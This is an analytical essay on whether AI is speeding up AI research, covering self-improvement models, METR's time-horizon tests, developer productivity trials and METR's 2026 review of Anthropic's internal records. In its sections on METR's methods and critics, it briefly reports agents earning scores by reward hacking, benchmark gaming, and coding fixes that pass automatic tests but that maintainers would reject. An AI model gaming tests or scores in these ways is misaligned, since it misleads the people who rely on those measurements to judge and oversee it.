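The factor of 5.4 applies only at the moment when RL flattens. Improvements get harder to find as they accumulate, so a constant pace takes more effort every year. Suppose the invented company had to triple its research effort every year to keep getting 0.3, in line with the growth Cunningham and colleagues assume. To keep getting 0.7, it would have to multiply its effort by 3<sup>2.33</sup>, or about 13, every year.

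If AI instead raises effort 5.4-fold once, and effort then triples every year as before, other research yields

$$\frac{0.3}{1 - \tfrac{4}{7}\, 3^{-t/2}}$$

units a year after *t* years:

| Years after RL flattens | From other research | Total pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.64 |

The pace falls back towards the 0.6 that the company would have had without the speedup. Its models stay ahead of where they would otherwise have been, but the lead stops growing. If improvements did not get harder to find, the single speedup would hold the pace at 1.0 indefinitely.

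### When the gains compound

To hold the pace while improvements get harder, AI would have to multiply research effort by a further factor of 4.3 each year, on top of the usual tripling. If the AI is very fast, the human share of the original work would have to fall from 18 percent to about 4 percent after one year and 1 percent after two. This can happen only if AI takes over more of the remaining work as it becomes more capable.

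Tadepalli estimated that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs humans. At that rate, the company needs about 1.6 doublings a year. The recent pace is 2.8. If software stopped contributing, growth in compute alone would give about 1.5, just short of what the company needs. These figures combine rough estimates with invented numbers, but they suggest that partial automation could keep compounding for a while after the gains from RL flattened.

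*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) makes a similar distinction for coding agents that improve themselves. If the set of code changes an agent can reach stays fixed and there is a limit to how good the code can get, returns diminish. The agent can avoid this only if the set keeps expanding. Running the same agent more often finds more of the changes it could already make, so the company needs agents that can make new kinds of changes.

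A limit on compute leads to a constant rate instead. The lecture notes *cs 2881r week 6 recursive self improvement* model the growth of intelligence *I* with compute *C* as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \propto I^{\alpha} C^{1-\alpha}$$

where *α* is the weight on intelligence. Dividing by *I* gives a growth rate proportional to (*C*/*I*)<sup>1−*α*</sup>. If intelligence grows faster than compute, this ratio falls and growth slows until both grow at the same rate. Better AI research can push up the level of *I*, but the chip supply sets the long-run pace. An explosion in this model requires AI to speed up the growth of compute as well, and by more than in proportion to its intelligence.

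Even compounding gains need not lead to an explosion. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* emphasises the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. Progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. A company whose staff have to review every new model can't get it that low, though its progress could still grow faster than exponentially.

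### Can AI take over the rest of the work?

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that the human share will keep shrinking. Lambert accepts that AI models are becoming central to AI development. But a runaway process requires that models can keep improving themselves, that the improvements get larger each time, and that losses don't grow. Lambert expects friction to break all three assumptions, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in hindsight.

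Much of the friction arises because only a narrow part of research can be automated. Agents can already lower a model's test loss on their own, for example with Andrej Karpathy's tool autoresearch. But a lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful, and the best researchers get many ideas to work together. Lambert says more than 90 percent of the challenge in post-training is in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at other things. Lambert also recalls that AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the choice of model designs, caused excitement but never changed Lambert's own work as a doctoral student.

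Lambert also cites the "complexity brake", an older argument from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Allen's evidence was that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence about AI because the number of patents is a poor measure of how much each one is worth.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is easier to check than this suggests. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026) lists measures of general ability that don't depend on any one training method, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. A search with a narrow goal can also find a method with broad uses. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation. They first developed reasoning models on school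 mathematics and simple coding problems.

Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is defining a measure that AI can't game and building the data and environments for it. Patel replied that the main improvements in pretraining data have been better filtering and synthetic data, which machine learning researchers can develop without expertise in other fields. His reply works better for pretraining than for the last few percent of post-training, where a company has to satisfy many goals at once.

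The disagreement matters most for the search for RL's successor. Lambert expects AI to automate engineering and then basic model research, including choosing architectures and settings, but sees no simple next step after that. AI would make the industry "supercharged at hill climbing", meaning steady improvement towards a measurable goal, but wouldn't necessarily produce a new paradigm such as models that keep learning from use. Patel's examples show that hill climbing can improve a new paradigm quickly once somebody has thought of it. They don't show that AI can come up with one, so people may still have to do that under partial automation.

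### Adding more agents

Lambert's second source of friction is that many copies of similar models tend to find the same solutions while they wait for human supervision. One researcher can use three or four agents well. Some people can direct 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Lambert thought it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 AI workers at one problem.

In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to Patel (quoted in Smith 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). This disproves the strongest version of Lambert's claim. But checking a proof by computer takes almost no computing power, whereas testing a new training method may require an experiment that takes a lot, so 10,000 agents might have to wait for chips.

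In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) distinguishes speed from intelligence. Naam argues that more agents solve many problems faster, but that their gains on harder problems diminish very quickly and may stop. When Naam extends curves from experiments and the assumptions in models of an intelligence explosion to a billion agents, the experimental curves end up far lower.

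How striking this looks depends partly on the choice of axes. Suppose each tenfold increase in agents adds one unit of ability. The curve seems to flatten almost at once if the number of agents is plotted on a linear scale, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. On either scale, going from one agent to a billion adds nine units. Naam also sets one unit equal to each curve's own gain from one to ten agents, which hides how large that first gain was. Returns still diminish, because each additional unit takes ten times as many agents. But no experiment has come near a billion agents, so the extrapolation is very uncertain.

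Lambert also names company politics as a source of friction, since leaders decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips. Lambert considers the effect of politics on the pace very minor by itself, but it makes a company unlikely to hand its whole research budget to AI systems and wait for the result.

### Naam's case for diminishing returns

Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) estimates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. Naam calls the calibration tentative and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

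Cunningham and colleagues found a smaller shortfall. By their figures, the loop would have to be about 1.7 times stronger if AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, or 3.5 times stronger if it only doubled their productivity. Linch (2026) reports in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that Anthropic's staff now estimate a 12-fold speedup. That would be enough to make up the shortfall if it came from the same 16 index points that Cunningham and colleagues studied, but the gain per point is smaller if the staff were describing newer models with higher scores.

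Naam's most striking figures come from OpenAI, where researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. A power law through these two figures has an exponent of

$$\frac{\ln 1.6}{\ln 124} \approx 0.10$$

so doubling the tokens would add only about 7 percent more experiments. Two figures can't confirm that a power law fits, however, and the number of experiments is an imperfect measure of useful research. A shortage of chips would hold it down even if agents made each experiment much better. The extra tokens may also have gone into coding or analysis. The figures are good evidence that token use exaggerates research output, but weak evidence about how far output has risen.

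Agents also appear to complete shorter tasks inside companies than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the lengths of tasks on which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time. For the same models, benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. An estimate for the most advanced models at the start of September is 26.7 hours, compared with internal figures that work out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

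Agents can take on much longer tasks if a lower success rate is acceptable. OpenAI's agents finish 80 percent of tasks that take people 12 minutes, and 46 percent of research tasks that take people two to four hours. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher hours if its failures are easy to spot, so the 12-minute figure understates what partial automation can do. It is a better guide to how long agents can work without anyone checking them.

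Naam responds to several criticisms, including that some of the tasks may be impossible. If 15 percent of them were, an agent would need to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Another criticism is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the benchmark estimates rely, may not be the ideal measure. If each additional index point requires the same percentage gain in efficiency, steady progress on the index means exponential growth in efficiency. To show that the loop is getting stronger, the index itself has to rise at an increasing rate.

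In September, Naam argued that there was no sign of such acceleration. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled counts against this. Smith quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Naam objects, fairly, that Anthropic made METR withhold the most compelling evidence, but that doesn't make the estimate wrong.

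A doubling is also compatible with diminishing returns. Smith describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated while each unit of it has become more expensive. Naam notes that Anthropic credits more powerful AI with *maintaining* the pace. If so, the company is already using part of its speedup to offset harder research, which leaves less to replace the gains from RL.

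Linch expects more doublings, to 4 times the old pace and then 8, because there is no strong reason to think the process will stop. The invented company would need far more research effort to do this. With RL at 0.1 and compute at 0.2, a pace of 1.0 takes 5.4 times the original effort, a pace of 2.0 takes 32 times and a pace of 4.0 takes 152 times, before counting the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Linch adds that even if the doubling was a one-time jump, reasonable extrapolations put superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029. So a single speedup could be enough for full automation if it doesn't fade first.

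### How to recognise compounding

One doubling of the pace doesn't show whether the gain is one-time or compounding. If the pace then stays level, the gain happened once, but if it doubles again without faster growth in chips or staff, the gains are compounding. METR's range for Anthropic is 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so a further rise from 2 to 2.5 times would be hard to detect.

Once RL gains flatten, the total pace of progress becomes even less informative. At the hypothetical company, it stays at 1.0 while the contribution from other research more than doubles. An observer would have to measure that contribution separately from those of RL and compute, and check whether it keeps rising. The company could also record which tasks people still do. If the list is the same a year later, Amdahl's law still sets the same limit on the speedup.

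The forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes testing the question with experiments because experts disagree widely. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) shows what a small test needs. The same run has to produce several successive improvements, since a single one could be luck. Every new agent has to get the same budget, so that extra compute can't explain its gains. The improvements also have to carry over to tasks that weren't used to select them, and the final agents have to compete with a strong agent developed by people.

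A company could apply the same rules to whole models. It would keep the chips and staff for one research programme constant, let each generation of models help build the next, and measure how long each equal-sized gain in efficiency took. If the intervals kept shrinking, the gains would be compounding. If they stayed equal, the pace would have settled, and if they grew, the speedup would be fading.

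## Tests of AI on research and engineering tasks

METR runs the most closely watched public tests of how much research and engineering work AI agents can do. Its main measure, the time horizon, is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. Time horizons should grow more slowly if the gains from reasoning RL are flattening, and AI should succeed at long tasks that resemble research if it is about to automate research.

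### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) measures tasks by how long they take human experts. METR chose this measure because agents struggle more with long sequences of actions than with single steps. The time an expert needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model could do it.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first times people on its tasks, paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, or an estimate where METR has no reliable timings. Each agent then attempts every task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers correct any scores an agent earned by reward hacking.

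METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the task's length *t*. One way to write it is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}}, \qquad h_{80} = \frac{h_{50}}{4^{1/\beta}}$$

where *h*<sub>50</sub> and *h*<sub>80</sub> are the 50 and 80 percent time horizons and *β* measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Those figures imply a *β* of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 roughly a one-in-four chance at an eight-hour task.

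The chance of success is an average over very different tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time and never solved another third. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI can replace two hours of an employee's work. METR's testers start each task without any background, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and someone who knows the project would often finish sooner.

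### The record since 2019

METR originally found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and recalculated. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the new doubling time for models from 2024 onwards was about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

| Model | METR's estimate published | 50 percent time horizon |
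|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about one work week |

The last figure comes from a new set of tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information for both this figure and the latest doubling time, 3.6 months. The table is roughly consistent with that pace, since a 40-hour week is about four doublings from GPT-5's horizon and METR published the two estimates 15 months apart.

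The pace surprised people who follow these figures closely. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, after METR had tested Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

Reasoning RL probably caused much of the faster growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speedup on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where RL works best. It found none on WeirdML V2, which tests how well models write machine learning code for unusual problems. Models take that test without external tools, a setup that recent RL training had not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a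 change.

More RL did not bring sudden jumps in AI's time horizon. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having thought that much larger RL runs might raise the horizon to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached little more than two. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

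METR's results up to November 2026 don't show the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027, at least on this kind of task, even though RL compute had probably stopped growing at its early pace by then. Even if the slowdown comes later, two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven will have made horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, which is equivalent to about two extra years at the old pace.

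### The gap between 50 and 80 percent

Some readers of METR's data see a slowdown in the 80 percent horizon that doesn't appear in the 50 percent horizon. One of them, commenting on *METR Time Horizons*, wrote that the 80 percent horizon was flat after GPT-4, rose steeply as companies scaled up RL, and returned to the older, slower trend after o3. The commenter attributed the slowdown to RL already using so much compute that companies could no longer easily increase it another tenfold or a hundredfold.

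If the 50 percent horizon grows faster than the 80 percent horizon, *β* must be falling. At a *β* of 0.8, the first is nearly 6 times as long as the second, and at 0.5 it is 16 times as long. A model with a low *β* completes some very long tasks but still fails at some fairly short ones. This limits automation because a company can use an unreliable agent only where its mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. If a project has ten steps that must all go right, and an agent has an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each, it has about an 11 percent chance of finishing the project.

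Noise could also explain the gap. Another commenter pointed out that Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon lies close to the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, so its 12-hour horizon at 50 percent may have been partly luck. METR staff had given a similar warning about several recent models.

Fithian (2026) gives a third explanation in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's curve assumes that every tenfold increase in task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Without this assumption, Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises across tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, but rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

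The 80 percent horizon was 20 minutes for o3 and 25 minutes for GPT-5, near the end of the easy range. Even if models improved at a constant rate, their 80 percent horizons would rise quickly through this range and then more slowly, the pattern the commenter blamed on RL. The 50 percent horizon was already past the easy range with o3 and has kept growing quickly since. The gap between the two horizons is therefore weak evidence that RL gains are flattening, but it is a good reason not to treat a 50 percent horizon as a measure of what AI can do unsupervised.

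### Why recent models are hard to measure

To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

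The timings are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis without treating the timings as exact. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Such errors in the human task times barely affect the doubling time, which changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length, which could happen if METR used stronger testers for its harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data.

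Other critics object to the tasks themselves. *How to game the METR plot* argues that only 14 tasks largely determined how people saw AI progress in 2025. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could have trained its models on similar problems, even by accident. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the software tasks contrived and unrealistic. One of METR's own studies, listed in its *Notes*, supports part of this criticism. METR asked people who maintain software projects to review fixes that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. All the fixes had passed the automatic tests, but the maintainers would have rejected about half.

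### METR's November 2026 update

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tried to address both problems by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. On the long tasks, the exponential trend continued, with the horizons of about a work week that Faisal reports. Timing people on every task of that length would be impractical, because three successful attempts at a 40-hour task take three weeks of skilled work. METR therefore estimated how long many of the new tasks would take a person, and those estimates are harder to check than measured times.

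Two of the open-ended tasks tested judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers graded the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

On the first task, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR staff considered none of the AI designs useful. Yet it also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas the models of a year earlier were clearly below it. Both could be true if a design can clear the bar without being good enough for a researcher to use. The ratings suggest real progress in a year, but METR can't calculate a doubling time from them as it does for software. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers who worked on the update, expects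 trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Designing an evaluation is a good test for this purpose because AI companies need people to do it and no program can score the result. But it tests only one kind of judgement. A model that designs mediocre evaluations might be good at choosing between two training methods, or much worse at it.

### Trials of developer productivity

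A productivity trial measures how much AI helps a person, rather than what it can do alone, as a time horizon does. METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers. For each task, it randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, then compared how long the tasks took. AI made the developers 19 percent slower, a figure that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* repeats. People still quote this result, but the models tested are now far out of date.

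METR's follow-up, *Progress Report* (2026), covers December 2025 to February 2026. Unlike the earlier study, it concludes that newer models probably sped developers up materially. METR also decided that it could no longer trust this kind of trial because developers had changed how they worked.

In METR's follow-up, some developers refused to take part or held back certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk doing it by hand. The true speedup was therefore probably larger than the raw data showed. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI makes five of them three times faster but doesn't affect the rest. All ten would take about 13 hours with AI instead of 20, a speedup of 1.5 times. If the developer withholds the five that AI helps with, the trial shows no speedup.

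Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time taken on each task misleading. If someone works on three tasks together and finishes them all after three hours, each one appears to have taken three hours instead of the usual two. By that measure AI has slowed the developer down, even though the three tasks would have taken six hours without it.

Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) piloted a design that avoids task selection by giving every participant the same problem, which was to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and allowed eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked about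 1.8 times as fast.

This speedup is on top of any speedup Opus 4.6 already gave, since everyone in the comparison used AI. It was also measured on a single task with an automatic score, a kind of task on which Anthropic's models were already strong. A company would see the full 1.8-fold gain only if all its research were like this task.

### Contests and discovery rates

Another way to look for an effect of AI is to check whether real problems are being solved faster. In April 2026, METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in as little time as possible, and classified the contributions of people and agents to the improvements. Every record comes with a date and code that others can run, so the contest is a much more realistic setting than an invented exercise.

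The rate of new records is hard to interpret because it depends on how many people take part and how many improvements are left to find. If records keep arriving at the same rate after agents join, the agents may have contributed nothing, or they may have made up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Authorship can also be unclear, for example when a person suggests an idea and an agent makes it work.

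In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had accelerated them. Each field has a weakness as evidence about AI research. Reports of security flaws can increase just because more people look for them. Famous mathematical problems are solved so rarely that a change in the rate takes a long time to confirm. Algorithms are closest to AI research, but an algorithm that is faster in theory may not make a model better or cheaper to train.

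A few weeks after that study, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so a count that ended in August would badly understate what AI can now do in mathematics.

### How far AI research resembles mathematics

These tests show that AI is very good at carrying out research once somebody has specified the goal, but they show much less about whether it can choose the goal. The success in mathematics makes this distinction more important because it shows how far AI can go on a problem that people chose. Mathematicians had stated the Navier–Stokes problem decades earlier, but the agents still had to find ideas that people had failed to find in all that time, so their work was more than execution.

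Some AI research has the same form. For example, "reach this pretraining loss with half the compute" is a precise goal, and a program can measure the result. A company that assigned 10,000 agents to such a goal might find methods that no human researcher would have thought of.

But an experiment is a less reliable check than a proof. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so mathematicians can let agents try almost any number of approaches. Suppose agents propose 10,000 changes to a training method, of which 100 are real improvements. If a small experiment detects every real improvement but also passes 5 percent of the useless changes by chance, the company is left with 595 apparent improvements, of which only about one in six is real. Repeating the experiments can remove most of the others, but that takes more chips, and some changes that work in a small model will fail in a large one.

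The goal of a mathematical problem such as Navier–Stokes also stays fixed as people make progress on it, whereas an AI benchmark loses much of its value once models learn to do well on it. Someone then has to decide what the next models should be good at and how to measure it. METR's evaluation-design task is close to this work, and AI performance on it was only borderline in November 2026.

Research therefore resembles mathematics most when it improves an existing method. The evidence from these tests is already fairly strong for an automated coder, because METR can score most of the skills it needs. However, OpenAI's models do less well on real tasks from its employees. The tests provide little evidence about when AI could run research by itself, because a company whose RL gains had flattened might need to find a new paradigm before it had any good way to measure one.

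## What has been observed inside AI companies

Finding out whether AI makes a company's models improve faster requires the company's own records, because tests on set tasks only show what an AI can do. Anthropic gave METR access to such records from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and METR published its assessment on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work for those eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff.

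### What METR could see

Anthropic gave METR metrics on pretraining and RL, figures for training compute in each domain, and benchmark scores for internal models, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the assessment. METR also saw headcount, data on how much staff used AI, Anthropic's analyses of the resulting speedup, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa reports that this was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

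Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work. But Anthropic did give METR free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

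### About twice the earlier pace

Most of METR's team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old pace.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Both indexes use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In a simple form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

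$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - d)}}$$

where *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with ability. This lets a company compare models that never took the same tests, as long as enough other models link the tests together.

METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or roughly two years of Anthropic's earlier progress per year. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices in the analysis, chiefly its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa adds that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

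The assumption about difficulty matters because the best models now answer nearly every question correctly on many benchmarks. If *a* is 1, raising a score from 95 to 98 percent takes the same gain in ability as raising it from 50 to 72 percent. A few faulty questions can therefore distort the estimated ability of a very strong model, and the models since October 2025 are the strongest in the data.

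When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures are too low, part of the measured acceleration is not real.

I would not be confident of a doubling based on the public numbers alone. METR also based its conclusion on other internal evidence, much of which it considered more informative than AECI.

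### How METR reached 80 percent

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If the pace had doubled, for example, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the original. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and did not calculate the figure from a formula.

Anthropic's training compute was already growing during the earlier period, so compute could explain the faster pace only if its own growth had sped up. METR saw the compute data and is confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. It thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main factor by October 2026. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the conclusion about AI.

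The staff interviewed had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation that Anthropic replaced with the words "redacted non-AI factor", as dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform*.

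METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company also uses compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and that counting these chips cuts AI's share to less than half. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which software progress is proportional to

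$$L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

where *L* is research labour and *K* is compute for experiments. If both grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55 percent of the combined effect (measured in logarithms). Should METR's 80 percent cover both, AI's labour alone would account for about 44 percent.

Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, and METR's confidence about training compute doesn't show whether Anthropic added them. If Anthropic bought chips for experiments only because AI had made its researchers fast enough to use them, AI arguably caused the acceleration from those chips too. But separating the chips' contribution from AI's direct contribution still matters for predicting future acceleration, because a company can't keep multiplying its experiment compute as quickly as its number of agents.

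### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact anything in the assessment that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

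Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of the conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

Commercial secrecy is a plausible motive for withholding these details. Competitors could use an estimate of Anthropic's algorithmic progress to judge how much improvement is possible, and a list of bottlenecks to decide what to work on. But outsiders could also use the estimate to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of more compute, and the list to help judge whether progress will keep accelerating. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck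 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check that finding, although the case for compounding gains depends on it.

Anthropic also withdrew from a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

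METR was able to give a more reassuring answer about autonomy. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration so far therefore comes mostly from AI helping people, and Anthropic had not reached full automation when the pace roughly doubled.

### Anthropic's own figures

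The amount of code merged per contributor rose eightfold, with most of the rise coming in 2026, when Claude was already writing most of the code. According to Kwa (2026), the amount was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times that level in the first quarter of 2026.

Claude also needs less correction than it used to. On the most open-ended coding tasks, its success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic had another copy of Claude judge these sessions, and the company warns that changes in the mix of work can affect the figures. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another and found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days.

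One experiment tested something closer to a whole research project. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

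The fourfold productivity estimate comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. Respondents estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, but Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. The later 12-fold figure has a weaker basis, since it comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

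People are poor judges of their own speedup. AI slowed developers down in METR's early-2025 trial, but they thought it had made them about 20 percent faster. In May, METR (2026) had already objected to the small sample, coarse questions and question framing of an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to say what speedup its leaders believed in and suggested that a third party run the surveys.

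A controlled trial would be better, but a company would probably have the same selection problem as METR's follow-up, in which 30 to 50 percent of developers said they held back tasks (METR, 2026).

According to Brinsa, Anthropic estimated the progress speedup at just under 2 in the private version of its August 2026 risk report, and thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that a figure of roughly 2 would have been more informative to the public than the statement that the speedup was less than 2. METR disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, but accepted in its review that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low.

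### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa tried to work out a research speedup from the amount of code alone. Suppose a researcher used to spend a share *β* of the time on coding, now produces *M* times as much code, and gets no help with anything else. Under a standard formula from economics, in which each activity is worth less the more of it there already is, the research speedup is

$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

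if half the time went to coding.

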